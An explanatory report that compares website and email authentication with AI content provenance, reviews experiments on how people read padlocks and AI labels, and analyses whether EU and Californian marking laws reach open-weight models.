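Email originally let senders put any address in the "From" line. Domain owners can now prevent this with three kinds of DNS record. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lists the servers that may send the domain's mail. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) lets the sending server sign each message with a private key, and the DNS record contains the public key. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires a message to pass SPF or DKIM for the domain shown in the "From" line. It also specifies how the receiving server should handle a message that fails: deliver it as usual ("none"), treat it as suspicious ("quarantine") or refuse it ("reject").

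If Acme owns acme.com and sets its policy to "reject", a fraudster can't easily send an invoice from accounts@acme.com. But they can register acme-invoices.com, publish all three records for it, and pass every check. They could also open a free webmail account and enter the name of Acme's director as the sender.

Fraudsters who pose as a colleague or supplier to get a payment seem to work this way. The security company Agari examined thousands of such attempts in late 2019, and APWG reports that 57% came from webmail accounts, 39% from accounts on other domains, and about 4% from accounts that attackers had clearly broken into. Webmail providers authenticate their own users' mail, so the webmail messages would normally pass the checks. The figures cannot show how many of these fraudsters would have forged exact addresses without email authentication.

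### Who adopted email authentication, and why

*Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) scanned 12 million domains and found SPF records for 56.5% of them. Some owners use SPF to announce that their domain never sends mail. Among domains with an SPF record but no server for receiving mail, 53% (just over 200,000) had a record instructing receiving servers to accept no mail sent in the domain's name.

Adoption was much faster where a government could order it. In 2017, the US government gave federal civilian agencies a year to adopt all three standards, with DMARC at "reject". DMARC adoption among the agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), and later exceeded 99%. The order applied to a known list of domains whose owners had no reason to evade it. It could hardly have worked on fraudsters' domains, but adoption by the agencies was enough to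 protect their exact domain names.

Large mail providers can press senders to authenticate their mail because senders need it to arrive. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users fell by 75% after the company began requiring some form of authentication. In February 2024, Google added stricter rules for anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Yahoo introduced similar requirements. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail began enforcing its rules more strictly in November 2025 and may now temporarily or permanently reject messages that break them.

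Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's figures on the effect of the 2024 rules. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion over the year. If both figures have the same baseline, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. Valimail, which sells email authentication, also saw 2.5 million domains publish new authentication records in the first sixty days of 2024.

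These numbers measure authentication, not fraud. A newsletter that starts signing its mail reduces the count of unauthenticated messages as much as a forger who stops sending. Google also saw 50% more bulk senders follow its recommended security practices, so honest senders probably account for much of the drop.

The 2024 rules also accept the weakest DMARC policy, "none", as Suped points out. A company can therefore comply without asking anyone to block forgeries of its address. A fraudster who sends fifty forged invoices in the company's name is well below the bulk threshold, and would only have to get past the mail provider's other filters.

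### Browser rules for deceptive names

Browsers can protect people from some look-alike domain names without the attacker's cooperation. Suzuki and colleagues describe how, after the imitation of apple.com in April 2017, Chrome and Firefox began showing the "xn--" form of names that mix several scripts. A look-alike written entirely in one script could still appear in its original characters.

Chrome's rules have since become more detailed. According to Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, the browser now displays the all-Cyrillic "аррӏе.com" in Punycode because every letter looks like a Latin one and .com does not have many Cyrillic names. It also displays "googlé.com" in Punycode, because removing the accent produces the name of a popular site. Chrome can also show a full-screen warning that blocks a page whose domain is visually equivalent to one of the 500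 most popular domains or to a site the user has recently spent time on.

Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*, tested versions of five desktop and two mobile browsers from January 2015 to April 2020 with more than 9,000 domain names. Every browser had weaknesses that let an attacker display a convincing homograph. The rules did not always get stricter over time, and Chrome had started allowing some homographs it used to catch.

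According to Punycoder, a website about Punycode, Chrome's system is the most elaborate among the major browsers, but it still missed a substantial fraction of the crafted homographs in this study.

Stricter rules would also harm honest domain owners. Under Chrome's rule about accents, the Turkish portal döviz.com would appear as a string of code if doviz.com were on Chrome's list of popular sites. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, wants a domain to look the same in every copy of the browser, because owners could not otherwise know what their customers see. It also refuses to ban whole scripts because it aims to treat all languages and scripts equally.

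Punycode does not expose look-alikes made of ordinary characters. *Improving Homograph Attack Classification* (2020) notes that bl0gspot.com, with a zero, is unchanged in Punycode. Chrome's published rules do not cover added words or a different ending, so youtube-login.com and lemonde.ltd would pass. Only about one phishing report in 1,400 involved an internationalised name, so even perfect Punycode rules would have prevented very little phishing.

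### Logs, blocklists and takedown

Since April 2018, Chrome has required every newly issued certificate to appear in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) explains that domain owners can use these logs to find certificates wrongly issued for their domains, and shows that the logs can also reveal phishing domains. The SSL Store found its 15,270 "PayPal" certificates by searching these logs.

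A log helps only if somebody searches it, and a search for "paypal" would not find onlinecheckdevice.live. Publishing every certificate also exposes the names of private services their owners had not advertised.

Blocklists can catch names like that one because inclusion depends on what the page does. Google's Safe Browsing list helps protect more than two billion devices, according to Chromium. But someone has to find a phishing page before a list can include it, and the first victims may reach the page before then. Lists also differ greatly in what they include, as the 2019 count of homographs showed. Netcraft's 47,500 blocked sites show that a blocklist can work on a large scale, but the count doesn't measure how many people had entered their passwords before the block.

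Registrars and hosting companies can remove a site altogether. Each month in the third quarter of 2017, APWG found between 57,000 and 73,000 phishing sites on 15,000 to 18,000 domains, or about four sites per domain. Suspending one domain could therefore remove several phishing sites. Some of those domains belonged to people whose sites had been hacked, and suspending them would also have taken the owners' own sites offline.

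### Software that refuses the wrong address

A password manager stores each password with its domain and won't fill it in automatically on any other. It compares addresses exactly, so a fake apple.com spelled with identical-looking Cyrillic letters fails just as an obvious misspelling does. Someone who believes the site is real can still copy the password over by hand.

A passkey removes that possibility. When a customer sets one up with a bank, their phone or computer creates a pair of keys, sends the public key to the bank, and keeps the private key, recording the bank's domain with it. At each login, the bank sends a random number, and the device signs it along with the address of the site that requested the signature. On a look-alike domain, the browser finds no passkey for that address. A fraudster cannot get around this by forwarding the bank's random number to the victim, because the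 victim's device will not sign it for the wrong site. The victim has no secret to type in or read out over the phone.

Passkeys are probably the strongest protection against look-alikes described here, because they don't depend on anyone noticing or reporting a false address. But they protect only logins, so they don't help someone who reads a cloned news article or pays a false invoice without logging in. Many services also accept a password or a texted code when a passkey fails, and a fraudster can ask for those instead.

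### What corresponds to what in AI provenance

Most parts of these older schemes have a counterpart in AI provenance.

| Websites and email | AI provenance | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a domain | Signer of a manifest | A fraudster can be one |
| Certificate issuer that browsers accept | Issuer on a trust list | Attackers can look for the laxest |
| Domain-validated certificate | Valid signature on a picture | Links content to a key without vouching for its honesty |
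| Company name in an EV certificate | Signer's name in a checking tool | Two parties can have the same name |
| Look-alike domain with a valid certificate | Genuine credential in a similar name | Passes every technical check |
| Plain HTTP site | Unmarked content | Suspicious only when honest people rarely use it |
| DMARC policy of "reject" | A publisher's promise to sign everything | Lets software act when authentication is missing |
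| Passkey | Software that remembers a source's signing key | Compares identities exactly |

HTTPS is a better analogy for signatures on real pictures than for labels on AI output. Phishers adopted HTTPS because it made them look more trustworthy, which an AI label wouldn't do for a deceiver. If signatures become normal on real photographs, unsigned pictures will look more suspicious, as plain HTTP sites did by 2021, and fraudsters will want valid signatures too. A signature would then help only people or software that checked who had signed the picture.

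C2PA signatures may be harder for fraudsters to get than website certificates. C2PA's conformance programme requires legal agreements and evidence, while Let's Encrypt requires applicants only to place a string at their domain. But fraudsters don't have to join the programme themselves. They can buy a camera whose maker has joined and use it to take a signed photo of a fake image on a screen.

A publisher could make a missing signature informative by adopting an approach like DMARC's. Le Monde, for example, could announce somewhere software would check that it signs every video it publishes. A platform could then refuse any unsigned video presented as Le Monde's. This works for email because every message has a "From" line, which the receiving server uses to look up the domain's policy. A fake video may identify its supposed publisher only by a logo in the corner, so the platform may not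 know whose policy to look up.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A browser also has an advantage over a journalist checking a picture, because while it is connected to a site it can require the server to prove that it holds the right key. The journalist has no server to test and often doesn't know where the picture came from. It may have passed through a dozen phones and platforms, any of which may have removed its credential.

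Gmail could require bulk senders to authenticate their mail because honest ones could comply by changing some settings and DNS records. A platform that refused every unsigned picture would shut out honest people whose phones cannot sign. It could reasonably require signatures from advertisers or large publishers, who are more like bulk senders.

The biggest difference is that a phishing site needs continuing services from others: a registrar to keep its name active, a hosting company to keep it online and, to use HTTPS, an issuer to grant it a certificate. Each can withdraw its service, and investigators can follow the trail left in the public log and the DNS. That is how the US Justice Department could seize 32 Doppelganger domains.

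Someone who makes a fake picture with a downloaded model doesn't need a domain registrar, certificate issuer or web host. The picture has no certificate to revoke and doesn't appear in any certificate log. A social network can delete a post and close the account behind it, but copies remain on other sites and in private chats, where they are just as convincing.

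## Experiments on how people read padlocks, AI labels and missing labels

A passkey does not work at a false web address, whether or not its owner notices anything wrong, but a mark on a picture usually works only if a person sees it or notices that it is missing, understands it, and changes their mind. Researchers tested these steps on web browsers long before platforms began to label AI content.

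### Padlocks and company names

For *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Rachna Dhamija, Doug Tygar and Marti Hearst showed 22 people 20 websites and asked which were fake. The best imitation, a copy of a bank's site at bankofthevvest.com (with two v's in place of the w), fooled 90% of them even though they were looking for fakes. Almost a quarter of the participants ignored the address bar, the padlock and every other sign in the browser, and they made the wrong choice 40% of the time.

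A year later, Stuart Schechter and colleagues asked 67 bank customers to bank online while the researchers removed one security sign after another (*The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, 2007). When they removed the signs of an HTTPS connection, nobody withheld a password. They then removed the picture each customer had chosen for the bank to display to prove its identity at login. Of the 25 people using their own accounts, 23 logged in anyway. Participants who played the part of an invented customer took even less care.

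*An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (2007), by Collin Jackson and colleagues, tested extended validation certificates, which made Internet Explorer 7 display the name of the company behind a site. Twenty-seven people judged 12 sites. The company name did not help them spot a lookalike web address (a homograph) or a fake browser window drawn inside a web page. Participants who had first read a help file about the browser's security features were more likely than the others to accept a site, real or fake, if no phishing warning appeared.

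These samples are small, but Google later ran a test on ordinary Chrome users. Christopher Thompson and colleagues report in *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019) that hiding the company name on honest companies' sites left most measures of behaviour unchanged, so users would probably not notice its absence on a fake site either. That year, Chrome moved the name from the address bar to a panel that opens with a click. In 2023 it also replaced the padlock, after Google found that only 11% of participants in a study knew precisely what the padlock meant.

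If Le Monde signed all its videos, few viewers would be likely to notice an unsigned one.

### What a label does to belief in a fake

An AI label is easier to notice than a missing padlock because it appears on the suspicious item. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post, either labeled or unlabeled, with an AI picture that fact-checkers had found misleading.

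Labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A drop of 0.25 would leave the average viewer of a labelled post more doubtful than about 60% of people who saw the post unlabelled. Wording made some difference. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 and "manipulated" by 0.27. The largest reduction in the second, 0.34, came from a label that identified the picture as AI-generated and warned that it could mislead people.

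Labels had less effect on people's stated willingness to share, which fell by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations on average. A label that mentioned only AI made little difference. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which engagement with labelled content declined, so the survey answers may understate the effect on sharing.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested a more realistic mix of posts on 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Everyone judged the same 24 posts, which paired real or AI-generated pictures with true or false claims. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw a label on every AI picture, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong. People correctly rejected a false claim with an AI picture 84.9% of the time if the picture had a label and 82.1% if it did not,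 a difference of about three percentage points.

Other studies found even weaker effects, or opposite ones. In *It Works When It Works* (2025), Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong found that labels on political pictures convinced people that AI was involved but did not change how true they thought the pictures were. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels on written science posts made misinformation more credible and correct information less credible. That result is an outlier among those described here, and people may judge written science posts differently from pictures.

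### What people make of unlabelled items

In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed people false headlines, some with fact-checkers' warnings. These people doubted the headlines with warnings, but they believed the headlines without warnings slightly more than people who saw no warnings did, apparently because they assumed somebody had checked those headlines too. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

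Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), looked for the same effect with AI labels. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with pictures made or altered by AI, and asked whether each event had happened. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "misleading" for the other. The two labels were equally effective, reducing belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations. Belief in unlabelled pictures rose by 0.057 standard deviations.

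Most of that rise may have been harmless, because belief in real photographs increased by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, while belief in unlabelled AI pictures increased by only 1.1 points, which could have been chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to establish a difference between the two increases.

The roughly two-point rise in participants' belief in unlabelled pictures was also much smaller than a fully informed reader's would have been. Three of the six fakes were labelled, so only three of the nine unlabelled pictures were fake. Anyone who knew these figures should have reduced their suspicion of an unlabelled picture from 50% to 33%, but the participants did not know them.

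Larger experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the effect exists. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants in two experiments, found that labelling only some AI pictures made people more likely to think the unlabelled ones were authentic. Sanderson and colleagues found a total effect close to zero, which they attribute to two opposing tendencies that roughly cancelled out in their data. Seeing labels makes an unlabelled fake look more authentic by comparison, but it also reminds people that fakes are circulating, which makes them more suspicious of everything.

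Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people in a labelled environment are more likely to fall for unlabelled fakes. Part of their evidence is that people shown faulty labels rejected fewer AI-illustrated falsehoods than people shown correct labels. But a third of those falsehoods were missing their warning in the faulty-label group, so accuracy would have been lower there even if people had drawn no conclusion from a missing label.

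Their evidence is stronger for ordinary photographs with false captions. Both groups that saw labels believed the false captions more often than the control group did. For example, a real photograph of an old flood, presented as yesterday's, correctly has no AI label, so someone who takes the missing label as a sign that the claim is true is worse off than with no labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also discuss a 2024 experiment on written headlines, in which Altay and Gilardi found no such effect.

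### How many fakes need a label for labelling to help

Suppose labels reduce belief in a labelled fake by B points and increase belief in an unlabelled one by G points. If a share c of fakes has labels, average belief in fakes changes by

(1 − c)G − cB

Labelling reduces belief in fakes overall only if c is above G ÷ (B + G). The table applies this threshold to the two experiments with suitable figures, on a 100-point scale. The headline figures are the ones Pawelczyk and colleagues give for Pennycook's first experiment.

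| Experiment | Drop for a labelled item (B) | Rise for an unlabelled item (G) | Share of fakes that must have labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook, warnings on headlines | 3.2 | 1.1 | 26% |
| Pawelczyk, rise for all unlabelled pictures | 9.2 | 1.9 | 17% |
| Pawelczyk, rise for unlabelled AI pictures only | 9.2 | 1.1 | 11% |

In the August 2026 audit of four platforms, 33% of the deepfakes on risky subjects had a label. At that rate, labelling reduces belief in fakes in every row. The earlier estimate for deliberately deceptive pictures was 10%, or about 3% if most deceivers use generators that do not take part. At 10%, labelling makes almost no difference in the last row and increases average belief by less than one point in the others. At 3%, the increase is at most 1.6 points.

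The possible harm is therefore real but small. It may be smaller than the table indicates, because these participants saw labels on half of the AI pictures, and people who rarely see labels have less reason to draw conclusions from a missing one. It could also grow if months of using a platform teach people to rely on its labels. An individual attacker who uses an unmarked model, however, gets the G without incurring the B.

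Pennycook's second experiment suggests that also labelling some true headlines "verified" can remedy this. The extra belief in unlabelled headlines disappeared, because readers no longer took a missing label to mean that somebody had checked. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" on some videos with a suitable content credential. That label may not work as well, because it describes how someone made the video, while Pennycook's meant that a fact-checker had confirmed the story.

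### Distrust of honest pictures

Labels can also make people doubt true claims. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures. Across all posts, they were also slightly worse than the control group at telling true claims from false ones. That difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), but labels did not improve people's overall judgement. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* likewise found that labels made people less willing to believe and share true posts.

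The same happens with text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people thought an article was less accurate if it had an AI label, although the label did not make them more worried about misinformation in general. Altay and Gilardi found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or human-written, because they assumed that AI had written them entirely.

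Honest people may respond by hiding their use of AI. One creator interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout, but did not disclose it for fear that viewers would think the whole post was made by AI and scroll past.

Content credentials give viewers more information than a label does, but people can misread them too. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng and colleagues had 595 social media users in the US and UK rate pictures and videos in an ordinary feed and then in one that displayed provenance. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that provenance often reduced trust in deceptive media, particularly when it revealed that someone had combined several pictures. But when participants could not trust the provenance information, some disbelieved honest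 media. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, these participants had confused the credibility of the provenance record with that of the media.

This matters because a harmless edit can break a genuine picture's credential. However, everyone in the experiment saw the ordinary feed first, so some of the change may have come from being asked to judge media a second time.

Many people suspect that real pictures with no label are AI-generated. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI picture. Many who saw the photograph thought it was synthetic, and labels did little to correct the mistakes. People who believed they had seen an AI picture were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, and rated the outlet correspondingly lower, even when the picture was a real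 photograph. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so some of the gap may exist because people who already distrusted the outlet were quicker to suspect its picture.

Many people doubted the labels even when all of them were correct. In an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 67% of the participants who saw correct labels throughout thought some AI pictures had gone unlabelled, and 49% thought some real ones had a wrong label. The question may have prompted some of these answers. But Meta met the same suspicion in practice, and changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after users complained that it had flagged their real pictures.

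### The liar's dividend

As people learn that convincing fakes exist, it becomes easier for anyone caught on camera to dismiss a real recording as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. Scientific American's *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough* describes an attempt to do this in a lawsuit over a driver's death. Tesla's lawyers suggested that a real 2016 recording, in which Elon Musk made unfounded claims about the safety of self-driving cars, could be a deepfake.

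In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work on voters. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned of a real scandal and then read an invented response from the politician involved. Falsely calling the story misinformation won back more support than apologising or staying silent. This worked when the scandal was reported in writing but had little effect when it was shown on video.

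The result for video is encouraging, but the experiments preceded today's video generators, and voters may now find it easier to believe that a video is fake. The experiments also did not include marks, so they cannot show whether a valid credential would weaken a false denial. It ought to help if people trust it. But once most broadcasters sign their videos, a politician filmed on an old phone can point out that the recording has no signature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a missing credential as no evidence either way, but that is unlikely to persuade the politician's supporters.

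A forged mark would help a dishonest politician more. The experiments suggest that many people would disbelieve what a real photograph shows if an attacker got a detector to report AI involvement in it.

### Could marks leave people worse off?

The argument that AI labels could increase trust in unlabeled fakes is older than most of the experiments. In *The False Positives of AI Watermarking* (July 2023), the Foundation for American Innovation considered a proposal to require a bright red border around every AI picture. It predicted that such a law would increase trust in deepfakes without the border, which anyone could still make with open models. Germani and Spitale (2026) make a similar case in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, without an experiment of their own.

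The experiments on unlabelled items found an effect in the direction this prediction implies, but a very small one. On the figures in the table, labels increase average belief in fakes only when few fakes are labelled, and then by one or two points out of 100. Sanderson and colleagues found almost no effect. There is better evidence for the objection about honest content, since several experiments found that labels reduce belief in true claims. How much that matters depends on how often people illustrate true claims with realistic AI pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough examples on fact-checking sites and had to write true captions for misleading pictures.

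In a Time opinion piece, *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) worries that people will put too much confidence in content marked as genuine. The browser padlock is the best precedent, since most people did not know exactly what it meant and most phishing sites eventually had one. People could make a similar mistake with a camera's signature. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that promotional material has sometimes overstated what content credentials can do. Young and colleagues want guidance on how to display signatures of different security levels, to avoid misplaced trust.

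The damage from that mistake should depend on how easily deceivers can put a genuine signature on a fake, as the Nikon flaw allowed. The most direct test of Ziv's claim would measure how much people believe a fake with a valid camera signature, and none of the experiments described here did that.

### How far survey results carry over to daily use

Surveys make labels unusually hard to miss. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told people in the labelled groups that the platform marked AI pictures, and put each question next to the post. On a phone, people look at a post for a few seconds, and some labels appear only after a click, so labels probably have smaller benefits and side effects there than in surveys.

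Participants also had little to lose. In Schechter's study, people playing a role took more risks with an invented customer's password than other participants took with their own. Someone about to send money may therefore check a picture more carefully than a survey participant would.

Pawelczyk and colleagues and Höltervennhoff and colleagues also blurred the account names to isolate the effect of the label, which removed most clues about who was posting. In real disputes, the source can matter more than the technology. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies to a recording that an Israeli news presenter posted in March 2024. In it, Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes, but Sudanese fact-checkers found that AI had generated the recording. Only 10.3% of the comments raised the use of AI. Most people who rejected the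 recording did so because it conflicted with their politics, and some believed it was real but disputed the presenter's account.

A ten-minute survey also cannot show what people learn from seeing labels for a year. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) proposes following one picture from its creation to a real dispute and giving each reviewer only the evidence they would normally have. This test would measure whether people make better decisions as well as whether the mark survives.

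The volunteers are also younger and more skilled than the public. People aged 55 or over made up 2.3% of the German sample but about 13% of Instagram's users in Germany. The older participants were more inclined to believe the AI pictures, and they were probably better with computers than most people their age.

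## Legal texts: whether marking duties reach open-weight models

The European Union, California and China have made it compulsory for many companies to mark AI-generated content. Whether these rules also cover someone who runs a downloaded model at home depends on whom each law names and what it counts as a generator.

### Whom the EU's AI Act binds

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of AI systems that generate pictures, video, sound or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market.

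A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name, even free of charge. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the marking duty also applies to providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU, though unforeseeable or unauthorised use is not enough by itself. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

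Whether the AI Act's marking duty covers an open-weight release depends on whether the release is a system or only a model. A model is essentially a file of weights, while a system is a working product built around one, such as an app. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50, so someone who gives away an open-source image app must make it mark its pictures. This duty does not apply to someone who publishes only the weights, though the European Commission encourages them to build marking into the model. Makers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as a systemic risk may also have to include marking among their safety measures.

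The distinction is hard to apply to a typical release. Developers often publish weights together with a short script that turns a prompt into a picture. The weights alone are a component, but with the script they look much like a system.

Article 50(2) requires both a mark on the content and a way for people who see the content to detect the mark. About half the companies in Indicator's August census seemed to offer no public detector of their own. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two, so an app maker with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000.

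The European Commission excludes source code, single words, translations and minor edits, such as correcting grammar or removing dust spots from a photograph, from the marking duty. Removing a person or object requires a mark if it changes the picture's meaning. The exclusion for minor edits could help against the attack in which someone erases a trivial detail from a real photograph to get an AI mark on it, since an editing tool would not have to mark such a change. But the tool would need to distinguish trivial details from meaningful ones.

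### The code of practice

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) sets out how providers can show that they comply. Signing is voluntary and does not prove compliance. Companies that don't sign have to justify their own methods and can expect more questions from regulators.

The code generally requires signatories to use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. At that length, the earlier toy detector still missed nearly every passage that gave the model little choice of words.

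Signatories have to test whether their marks survive screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, printing and scanning, as well as deliberate attacks. They must show low error rates, but the code gives no figure. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies use their own.

The code is more lenient where users control the software. Model makers are only "encouraged" to put a watermark in the model itself, and the laboratory tests showed that retraining can easily erase one. Signatories must keep their signing keys secret unless the setting makes this impossible, for example when the system runs on a user's own machine. The machine's owner could then copy the key and sign other files with it.

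Signatories must also forbid customers from removing metadata marks. For open-source systems and models, it is enough for the documentation to include a notice describing leaving the marks in place as good practice. The notice replaces only the ban on removal, so a provider of an open-source system must still mark its output. Users can then delete the marking code, as they could with Stable Diffusion in 2022.

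### One altered model, from upload to post

Suppose a developer in Berlin publishes the weights of an image model. A hobbyist retrains it on pictures of a politician and uploads the new weights under a pseudonym. An anonymous user in Lyon downloads them, runs them at home with a free program, and posts a fake picture of the politician taking a bribe.

The developer had no duty to mark because it published a model, not a system. If it also offers the model as an image service on its own website, it must mark the images from that service, but this does not affect the downloaded copy.

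The hobbyist has changed the model. A company that modifies an existing AI system and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system, according to the European Commission. The hobbyist, however, uploaded only weights, which are still a component. The site that hosts them has no duty either, because the marking and labelling rules in Article 50 apply only to providers and deployers. (Deployers are people and organisations that use AI systems professionally.)

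The maker of the free program is the most likely to have a marking duty. If the program comes with a model, it is probably an AI system, and its maker must include marking. If users load their own weights into it, its maker could argue that it is only a component. A user who wants unmarked pictures can choose a program that comes without a model, or remove the marking step from an open-source program.

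The user in Lyon doesn't have to label the picture. The Act requires deployers to visibly label deepfakes, but it excludes purely personal, non-professional use. The European Commission gives deepfakes that individuals post on social media as an example of this exempt use. Someone who regularly earns money from such pictures would count as a professional and would have to label them.

One could argue that the user is a provider, because the definition includes individuals, a system can be put into service for one's own use, and the exclusion for personal use covers only deployers' duties. But the guidelines' examples of own use are companies and public bodies. Even if a court accepted the argument, a regulator would still have to identify the user and find out what software was on their computer.

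The social network that shows the picture is not a deployer, because it only distributes what others made. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks, but this picture has none. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as election disinformation.

The picture can therefore reach the public without a mark or label, and possibly without anyone breaking Article 50. The politician may still be able to sue for defamation, because the exclusion for personal use does not affect other laws.

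### California's rules for generators, platforms and cameras

California's AI Transparency Act dates from 2024, and its rules for generators took effect on the same day as the EU's, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Companies must put a hidden mark in the pictures, video and sound they generate, let users add a visible label, and offer a free public detection tool. The marking duty does not cover text. Gonzalez (2026) reported in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* that some of the tools were missing when the law took effect. Members of the public cannot sue, so enforcement is up to the authorities.

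These duties originally covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that a new law, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September. The act now covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California.

This wording may cover developers of open-weight models, because California, unlike the EU, does not separate models from systems. If it does, it is unclear how they could comply. A developer who publishes weights doesn't make the pictures, so the weights themselves would have to produce the mark.

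A 2025 amendment, AB 853, adds duties for large platforms, meaning social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), a copy of the text in an online collection of AI laws, gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date for these duties. The platforms must detect provenance data in widely adopted formats, show users that it is there, and let them inspect it. They must not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible.

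The ban on stripping could greatly help someone who downloads a picture to check it. In the September 2026 upload test, 11 of the 17 files had a content credential before upload. If every platform had kept the credentials, a journalist could have recognised 65% of the files from their marks, up from the 24% that had a SynthID watermark.

From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must mark recordings by default on new devices sold in California. The mark must include the maker, the device, and the date and time. This duty does not depend on attackers cooperating, since it applies to real recordings. It would gradually reduce the number of honest people who have no proof that their recordings are real, though people will keep using older phones for years. The text does not expressly require a digital signature, and without one anyone could edit the mark.

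### The ban on hosting unmarked systems

AB 853 also regulates sites that offer downloads of a generative AI system's source code or weights. From 1 January 2027, these sites must not "knowingly make available" a system that doesn't add the marks the act requires of generators. SB 1000 has since rewritten some of the duties this ban depends on, so the ban's scope may have changed.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes an earlier, stricter version of the legislation. Its hosting ban applied regardless of what the host knew and required marks to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. That version also banned tools whose main purpose was to remove marks. The final text does not ban such tools, and its hosting ban includes the word "knowingly", as does a later analysis for the California Legislature.

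A host might comply by offering marking code with the weights, since the system as published would then add marks. The downloader could still leave the code out. A stricter reading would require the weights themselves to mark every picture, which would exclude most of today's open-weight image models.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation. For generators, platforms and device makers, each day counts as a new violation, so a year of non-compliance could cost about $1.8 million. The sentence on daily counting does not mention hosts. A site hosting 34,439 unmarked models, the number of celebrity models once on Civitai, would face about $172 million if each model were a violation, but only $5,000 if the whole failure were a single violation.

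Removing a model from a host resembles suspending a look-alike domain. In both cases, an authority acts against an intermediary it can find because the attacker is hard to identify. But suspending a domain stops it from working for every visitor, while removing a model only stops new downloads from that host. People who already have copies can still make pictures with them and upload them to a host in another country.

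Hosts also have a harder judgement to make than registrars. A registrar can look at a phishing page and see what it does, but a model host would have to run each upload and test its output for marks, or wait for a complaint.

The ban could still make unmarked tools less convenient, and convenience mattered to the one-off fraudster in the earlier insurance example. If the large sites removed unmarked models and easy installers disappeared with them, some casual deceivers might not look further, but a gang that already had its model would be unaffected.

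| Who | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Developer who publishes only weights | Encouraged to mark | Possibly bound; unclear how to comply |
| Company that offers an image app | Must mark and provide detection | Must mark and provide detection |
| Site that offers weights for download | No duty under Article 50 | From 2027, must not knowingly offer systems that don't mark |
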